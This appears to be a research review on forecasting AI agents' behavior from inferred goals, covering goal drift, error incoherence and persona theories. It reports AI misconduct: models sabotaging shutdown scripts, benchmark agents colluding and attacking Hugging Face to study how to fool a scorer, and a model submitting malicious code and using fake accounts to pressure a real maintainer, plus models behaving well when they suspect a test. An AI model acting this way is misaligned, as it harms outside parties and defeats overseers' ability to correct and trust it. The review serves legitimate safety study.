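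These results concern beliefs more than goals. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt supplied the threshold, the payoffs or the costs, so the observer already knew what goal the model was supposed to pursue. Bellot and colleagues showed how much an unknown belief can limit prediction even when the goal is known, and Smolin and Wilder show that a few questions can reveal the belief. They don't show what a model would do if nobody gave it a goal. Every problem had only two possible outcomes and ended with a single answer, and Smolin and Wilder leave multi-step tasks to future work.

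### Consistent and random mistakes

Hägele and colleagues ran models many times on the same question and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper calls variance ÷ error, the random share of the error, the model's "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0 for a model that makes the same mistakes every time to 1 for a model whose mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

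Suppose two models each get 60% of a set of two-option questions right. The first always misses the same 40% of questions, while the second has a 40% chance of missing any question. Each option scores 1 if the model picks it and 0 otherwise, and the error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. A wrong answer therefore has an error of 2, and both models average 0.8. The second model's average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.4 on the wrong one, so its bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

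| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always misses the same questions | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Misses every question four times in ten | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |

After watching the first model once, an observer could predict all its later answers to these questions. Nobody could predict the second model's next answer more than 60% of the time.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being shut down. In every setting, the random share was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

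Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had a substantially higher random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Length may still not be the cause, because a model may reason for longer on the runs where it is undecided. When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, the random share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

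Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of mistakes stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

### What random mistakes reveal about goals

A model that rarely makes mistakes can be easy to predict even if its random share is high. If the second model in the table improved until it got every question right 99% of the time, its random share would rise from 60% to 99%, but its variance would fall from 0.48 to 0.02. An observer who always predicted the right answer would be wrong only 1% of the time. Hägele and colleagues report that bias and variance both fall as models get larger. On a fixed set of questions, their results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because a larger model's answers can become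 more predictable overall while its few remaining mistakes become harder to predict.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, makes a similar objection. A model with tiny errors could count as highly "incoherent" and still pursue a goal that its developers didn't want. RobertM also argues that the random share didn't increase with model size in most of the experiments, and that mistakes caused by a lack of ability reveal little about what a model is inclined to do.

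The last objection matters most for goal attribution. A model that gives the wrong answer to a chemistry question probably doesn't know the right one, so whether it gives the same wrong answer each time is weak evidence about what it wants. The questions about shutdown are more relevant, but they measure what a model reports about itself, which may not match what it does.

Random behavior can also serve a goal. One commenter on the post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random between several moves. A good poker player, for example, bluffs unpredictably but always wants to win. An observer who knew this goal could predict that the player would usually come out ahead, but not what the player would bet next.

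The "hot mess" idea comes from an earlier essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the paper. The essay suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In reply to the criticism, Sohl-Dickstein conceded that parts of the blog post announcing the paper were sloppy, and revised it to describe the relationship between intelligence and random error as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein defended the effect of length as "extremely robust", and argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep steering toward the same unwanted outcome. In a reply to another commenter, RobertM noted that such a model could look friendly while being measured. Both points can be right, because the method would detect a hidden goal only in situations where the model acts on it.

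Some of the variation between runs also disappears once an observer knows how a run began. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A model may therefore reach different beliefs on different runs but act consistently on its belief within each run. An observer who had seen its earlier answers in a run could usually predict its later ones better than someone who had seen only other runs.

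### Drifting from an assigned goal

An agent's goal may also change during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated investment fund in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The prompt gave an agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks served that goal, and others served the competing goal of profit. One of their two drift scores takes the share of the budget that the agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal and subtracts it from the same share in an undisturbed run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

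The researchers first sent the agents emails and news articles that favored the competing goal. With a plain prompt, drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the assigned goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models did not always drift less. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding an instruction to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced drift in every model.

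In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. They drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep stocks from the profit phase than to buy more of them.

Length alone did not explain this drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less. When they kept the messages to the agents but replaced the agents' replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their own past behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

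Newer models drifted less in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests in this simulation.

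In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the prompt partway through. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so predicting that they would continue as before would have been more accurate than predicting from their current instructions. But in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from the drift they inherited. Whether the goal in the prompt or past behavior is the better predictor therefore depends on the model and the environment.

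Drift is easier to predict if the observer knows what else a model values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 requests and a standing rule, such as to skip a security check so the program runs faster. Comments in the code argued against the rule. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule to skip the check in every run. It rarely broke the rule when the rule favored security and the comments argued for speed.

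GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 generally drifted toward security and privacy. A forecaster who knew they valued these could have predicted which rules they would break, while one who attributed only the assigned goal to them would have been surprised. But Saebo and colleagues inferred the models' values from the same behavior the values were supposed to explain. Grok Code Fast 1 also differed from the other two models by drifting away from privacy.

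Without this kind of pressure, recent agents can keep to a goal for much longer. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian et al., 2026), four coding agents, including one based on GPT-6 Astra, built 3D browser games from written descriptions. The runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the logs show that the agents rarely lost track of the goal. Yet the best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as described. An observer who knew the goal could have predicted what the agents would try to build, but not which parts would fail.

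### Separating capability from length

Comparisons between models can be misleading when the tasks also differ in difficulty. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over 8,000 agent runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different action sequences per task, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Consistent runs were more often correct, partly because easy tasks produce both consistency and correct answers. Among easy tasks alone, the gap in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent behavior was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and close to zero for Claude.

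People give more capable models longer tasks, which can cancel the gain in predictability. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a simple mathematical model in which each step has the same independent chance of a fatal error. With a 1% chance per step, an agent finishes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. With a 0.1% chance, it finishes 90% of 100-step tasks but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks. If people give the better agent tasks that are ten times as long, its success is no easier to predict than before.

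Real failures don't always build up this steadily. The survey cites Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filling up. A forecaster could estimate how often breakdowns happen by watching many runs, but would struggle to predict which run would break down next.

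Predictability also depends on how much detail the forecast needs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably picked the same tools in the same order, but the details of their instructions to those tools varied. Variation in the order predicted failure, while variation in the details was harmless. A forecast of such an agent can therefore get the plan right but the wording wrong, as with Dennett's predictions about politicians. Consistency depended more on how clearly the task was specified than on the choice of model.

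Few of these studies tested breadth of context separately from length. Smolin and Wilder tested models in medicine and in a party game, but both tasks required the model to estimate a probability and act on it. Hägele and colleagues repeated the same questions, so they measured how a model's behavior varies within one context, not whether it carries over to another. Trhlik and colleagues varied the writing task and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences changed more often than those of the smallest model they tested. Greater capability may make a model's beliefs more consistent across contexts without making its preferences more stable.

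## How well have inferred goals explained misbehavior by AI agents?

When an AI agent causes harm that nobody asked for, investigators usually have a record of its actions and look for a goal that would explain them. Often several goals fit. Investigators can test one by changing a detail of the situation so that the competing goals would lead to different behavior, then running the agent again. They did this in some cases from 2025 and 2026, but in others they could only propose a goal that fit the record.

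### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some language models resisted being turned off. In the test, as described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model works through a series of questions and learns partway that asking for the next one will run a script that shuts it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's full account, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

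The models may have wanted to keep running, or they may have wanted to finish the questions and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. They may also have been trying to follow their instructions, which asked them both to answer the questions and to allow the shutdown, and wrongly decided that the questions mattered more. A prompt that puts the shutdown first should end the resistance if the instructions were the problem, but not if the models had a strong enough drive to survive or to finish.

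Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran this test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that the model was resisting shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

This result is evidence against a drive strong enough to override a clear instruction, at least in Gemini 2.5 Pro in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. A model might tend to keep itself running because that helps with almost any task, yet still allow shutdown when the prompt clearly tells it to. The test also can't distinguish a weak drive to survive from a weak drive to finish the task, because the clear instruction overrides both. Announcing the shutdown after the last question would distinguish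 them, because only a drive to survive would then give the model a reason to resist.

Palisade's researchers agreed that the models seemed driven to complete the task, and said they had never claimed the models had a general wish to survive. But they disagreed about how much clear instructions help. In their own tests, some resistance remained even with the wording that had ended Gemini's, and OpenAI's reasoning models often disobeyed instructions that were clearer still. Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. A forecaster who assumed that models follow whichever instruction has more authority would have predicted the opposite.

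*Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Someone who expected those models to comply would usually have been right, without any theory of their motives. The paper also discusses whether evidence that some models resist in some situations can support the much stronger claim that future models will resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe. That inference requires a motive that holds across very different situations, and the sensitivity to wording gives some reason to doubt that such a motive exists.

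Fortune (2026) reports on related University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that other models existed in the scenario. The models may have been imitating human loyalty, avoiding harm to any agent, or showing what the researchers called "AI solidarity". All three explanations predict the increase, so this experiment can't distinguish between them either. A test that put a person at risk instead of a model would be more informative, because a model that avoids harming any agent should protect the person too.

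### A warning from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory. The best-known subject, a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, seemed to combine signs into sentences. When Herbert Terrace's team studied the videotapes, they found that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers' signs.

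Palisade's 100,000 trials are more than anecdotal evidence, but repeating an experiment doesn't prevent researchers from attributing the wrong goal. An ape that copies its teachers can do so thousands of times. Terrace made progress by looking at what the teachers had done just before the ape acted, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda did so by changing the prompt. In both cases, the original result had not ruled out a simpler explanation.

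One reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that a single well-documented case shows what a system can do, and that waiting for a settled theory would be unwise if the danger is real. This is a good reason to publish such cases, but it is less help to a forecaster, who needs to know when the system will do the same thing again, and for that the motive matters. Another reply is that investigators can use words like "motive" carefully by saying in advance what they would count as evidence of a motive. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues also worked, came close to doing this in 2026.

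### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

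Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of finding a way to fool it. Stealing the answers would have been the obvious motive, but the agents had already worked out how to calculate the hidden code for any task. The agents held back from using such codes because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained in the wrong way.

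This is a reasonable inference, because agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to go on. It also depends on the agents having a false belief about the scorer, which is why wanting a high score led them to break into another company. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the codes they had. A forecaster who knew that they wanted a high score, and knew how the scoring worked, would have expected them to submit those codes and stop.

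A wish for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had finished, when the reports could no longer help them. But agents recruiting for these experiments often approached agents that had little of their budget left and so had less to lose. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own shortly before submitting, after deciding that a related plan put its score at too much risk. The goal of protecting one's own score first and then helping the others fits all of this, but investigators could formulate it only after seeing both kinds of behavior. An OpenAI researcher's alternative explanation was that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may have treated messages from other agents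 as instructions.

These explanations would predict different behavior if OpenAI ran the agents again under different conditions. If the agents learned that nobody would check their transcripts, those that wanted a high score should lose interest in the attack, while those that were following each other's instructions should still join in if asked. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. The Decoder reported that their agreement with OpenAI also left out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, a question METR had recommended that such investigations cover.

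The record does contain some weaker evidence for the proposed motive. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that turned out to be impossible, as an estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's tasks were. One of the main organizers also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the agents it had assigned found no connection to their tasks. This would be expected if the proposed motive were right, but that agent's transcript ended soon afterwards and it may just have run out of budget.

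An observer could have predicted which agents would take part without inferring a goal, by assuming that each agent would do what the others were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. The inferred goal is more useful for predicting what the agents would look for and when they would give up.

Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Their summaries may therefore have made the motives seem more sympathetic or coherent than they were.

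### Replaying an incident with changed details

AISI was able to rerun one of its own incidents. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

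Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". This suggested that the model wanted to solve the exercise within the rules and had mistaken a real person for part of it. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, and that the attack would have real consequences. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another system simulated realistic responses to its actions so that no one could be harmed. They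 counted the model as continuing the attack if it completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action.

The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. With about four of them, the model would usually say, if the researchers asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

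| Proposed explanation | Prediction with 16 clarifications | Prediction with a direct prohibition as well |
|---|---|---|
| It mistook a real person for part of the exercise | Stops | Stops |
| It wants to finish the task whatever the rules | Continues | Continues |
| It wants to finish the task but usually obeys direct prohibitions | Continues | Usually stops |
| It carries on with its earlier plan unless told to drop it | Continues | Usually stops |
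| **What happened** | **Continued in 25 of 25** | **Continued in 3 of 25** |

The replays are strong evidence against a simple mistake, but they don't distinguish between the last two explanations, because the edited summary still contained the model's plan for the next steps of the attack. The last explanation attributes no goal to the model beyond that plan, and it resembles Arike and colleagues' finding that trading agents copied their own past behavior.

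A wish to finish the task is also hard to reconcile with how the model behaved when one of the clarifications stated that the attack would bring it no closer to the data. A model that believed this and only wanted the data should have tried something else. But when Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each turn, it increasingly answered that the attack would help and that the maintainer was not a real person. The new evidence it saw did not justify the change. Claude Opus 5, used as a judge, found that this evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

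Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". To measure it, they listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real and counted how often each model used them. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, which is just as likely if a human maintainer uses such tools. All 15 arguments supported the convenient conclusion, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones. The researchers infer that the motive is probably to complete assigned tasks, but they call the evidence indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

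If they are right, Mythos 5's apparent beliefs depended partly on its goal, so an observer could not have predicted them just from knowing what information it had. This is a problem for the usual way of predicting behavior from goals. An observer who took Dennett's intentional stance would have credited Mythos 5 with knowing that the maintainer was real, and would have predicted that it would stop.

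The mistaken-belief explanation has more support in four other incidents, which Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In these incidents, Claude models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these cases.

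### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

A replay keeps most of the original situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, and the researchers measured how often a model then attacked someone outside the challenge. The table also gives the main reason in each model's reasoning when it did not complete an attack.

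| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
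| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's high rate shows that it didn't need to be given a half-finished attack to continue. The table also allows an unplanned test of goal attribution. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, so a forecaster using only that figure would expect the same behavior from both. But a forecaster using the models' reasons for not trying would expect GPT-5.5 to attack once the obstacles were gone, and Opus 5.5 to hold back.

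The replays of the original incident come close to that condition, because the model started with a working fake account. GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack in the replays and Opus 5.5 never did, so the reasons predicted better than the delivery rates. A fuller record of behavior would also have predicted this difference, because GPT-5.5 had sometimes developed and tested attacks in the new scenarios and Opus 5.5 had not. But the reasons were a poor guide for the other three of the five models. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly held back in the new scenarios because an attack was out of scope or harmful, yet they frequently continued the attack in the replays. The replays also differed from the new scenarios in that an attack was already under way.

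Opus 5.5's good behavior also has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained it to respect limits better, or it may have recognized that its conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of the new scenarios, while later Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Under either one, the model would behave well whenever it suspects a test. Telling them apart requires situations where it suspects nothing, which are hard to create for a model that is good at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet.

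Investigators could use replays for other kinds of misbehavior too. Suppose an agent weakened its developer's monitoring software and nobody knew why. An agent that was merely persistent should leave the monitoring alone when it doesn't get in the way of the task, while one that wanted to escape oversight should weaken it anyway. If the agent had misread its instructions, an explicit order not to touch the monitoring should stop it.

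## What else can a forecaster use to predict a widely deployed agent?

Investigators can replay an incident only after it has happened. Besides inferring an agent's goals from tests, a forecaster can ask the agent what it would do, watch it in invented scenarios, or look up how other models behaved. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 15 methods, including these three, on nine evaluations. It tested 12 models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without reasoning.

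### Other models as a baseline

Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model gives up a right answer when the user insists on a wrong one. A method predicts the rate in each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A method with a high score therefore predicts where a model misbehaves most, but its estimate of the overall rate could still be wrong.

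| Behavior | Average of other models | Model's prediction after seeing the test items | Tests on generated scenarios | Model's description of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking wrong answers that earn more points | 0.89 | 0.29 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Giving up right answers | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
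| Using forbidden tools under pressure | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, in a simulation | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| **All nine** | **0.53** | **0.24** | **0.14** | **0.04** |

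When a model described itself based on a summary of the situation, the description was almost useless for predicting its behavior. Showing the model the exact test items helped, but the average of other models' measured behavior was a much better predictor.

Blandfort and Pawar then checked whether the 0.24 reflected self-knowledge. They asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and the answers predicted the model's behavior about equally well (0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35). When they compared each model's answers with every model's behavior, the answers matched that model's own behavior only 0.02 better than they matched the other models' behavior.

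In another control, models were shown their own measured rates in other conditions and scored 0.19 when predicting the remaining rates. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, scored 0.28. The models' predictions seem to reflect how AI assistants tend to behave, but little of how each model differs from the rest. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. On harmful behaviors, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

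A low score can also mean that the measured rates are too noisy for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated c, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, and dropped the cases where it was too low. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the others, the share of predictable variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (r ÷ c)²

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. The share was about 4% for knowledge questions, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. An average contains only what models have in common, so it predicts poorly where they differ most. This is partly true by definition, since the formula uses the average's own correlation. The airline result is also uncertain, because it comes from seven conditions per model and the same average had a correlation of 0.32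 in the development data.

None of the 15 methods fitted a utility function to a model's choices, so the study doesn't show that inferred goals predict worse than the average. The closest method asked a model how often it would put one value ahead of another, and the resulting predictions had a correlation of only 0.09. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies of models' stated preferences and values lacked a baseline of this kind.

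### Replaying real conversations

A forecaster can use the average of other models only if someone has already measured them in the new setting. A developer replacing a deployed model has records of what users ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used such records at OpenAI, taking conversations with an earlier model, having the new model write the next response, and counting how often it misbehaved.

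Across three releases, most of the forecast rates of misbehavior were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts were right about the direction of the change 84% of the time.

Their simplest baseline was to predict that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this baseline on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior but were no more accurate overall. They did better on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine whose rates changed less. As with the economic models of risk, the more elaborate method had an advantage mainly where something had changed.

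The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, when the actual rate was 35.2. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

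Replays also look more like real use than ordinary tests do. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for replays was much closer to that for real conversations. Outside forecasters can replay public conversations instead, though less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

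Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and records of past responses. A judge model picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. Realistic replays don't guarantee accurate forecasts, though, and the researchers warn that their results don't cover sudden changes in a model's capabilities. They also tested new models with much the same users, so their results may not apply when an existing agent moves to a new job with different users.

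### Predicting from a character

When nobody has records from the new setting, a forecaster can start from how developers trained the model. A language model first learns to predict text, which includes the words of many real and fictional people. Its developers then train it to answer users as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this second stage mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model learned to imitate. To predict the effect of training on an answer, a forecaster should ask what sort of character would give that answer and expect the model to act more like that character elsewhere.

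This would explain a 2025 result that surprised many researchers. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who puts security holes in other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. The training didn't have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which also fits, since a helpful programmer might write it on request.

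Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Marks and colleagues describe research that found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave more, and weakening it had the opposite effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that harmful training draws on existing patterns, but notes that some earlier evidence for the persona account shows only a correlation.

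Other results fit a single character less well. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model on six kinds of narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Of the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. This makes the persona account harder to test but doesn't refute it, since a villain might also claim to be good.

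*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can instead weaken a model's ability to tell characters apart. After such training, models answering questionnaires in character gave more extreme ratings, and their answers varied more when the researchers repeated a question.

The account also gives little guidance on where misconduct will appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. A forecaster who expected a model trained on insecure code to become generally malicious would have been right about the direction of the change but could have been wrong about any particular request.

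Models also make mistakes that few human characters would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to a model's limited ability to play its character. That is plausible for arithmetic, but a forecaster who can explain any surprise this way will never learn that the account is wrong. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the account will hold as developers do more of the second stage of training, though their impression is that its predictions were no less accurate in 2025, when that stage grew substantially.

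### Predicting from what training rewards

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen starts from rewards instead of characters. Training strengthens whatever in the model led to rewarded behavior, so a forecaster can list the motives that would have led to high rewards and work out how a model with each motive would act after release. Mallen's example is a coding agent that gets points for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive could lead the agent to earn the most points.

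| Motive | Why it does well in training | Likely behavior after release |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting reward, or wanting to be selected | The agent does whatever scores highest | Continues to do what would score well |
| Wanting something in the long term that requires being deployed | The agent behaves well so that developers will deploy it | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A patchwork of narrow motives | Together they cover every situation in training | Depends on the motives, and may be much the same as in training |

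An agent that does what its developers intend gets less reward if the reward is flawed, because it doesn't use tricks such as satisfying a faulty test. The three motives in the table can produce identical behavior in training, an ambiguity also found in inverse reinforcement learning. Mallen suggests distinguishing the first two by credibly offering an agent a high reward for something harmful. An agent that wants reward will accept, while one that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse.

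Anthropic researchers produced a model that cheated for reward when coding but behaved well in chats, which is some evidence for a patchwork. This result fits poorly with a simple version of the persona account, which would predict that cheating at code makes the model less honest everywhere. On the other hand, Mallen thinks many current models finish training without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, so their behavior stays closer to what they learned from text.

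Mallen therefore combines rewards with a judgment of how likely each motive was to arise in the first place, and much depends on that judgment. For example, many different long-term goals would lead an agent to seek deployment, and Mallen counts this in favor of long-term motives. One commenter objected that such counting means little without knowing which goals neural networks tend to learn. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. Mallen's definition of a motive is also broad enough to describe any behavior.

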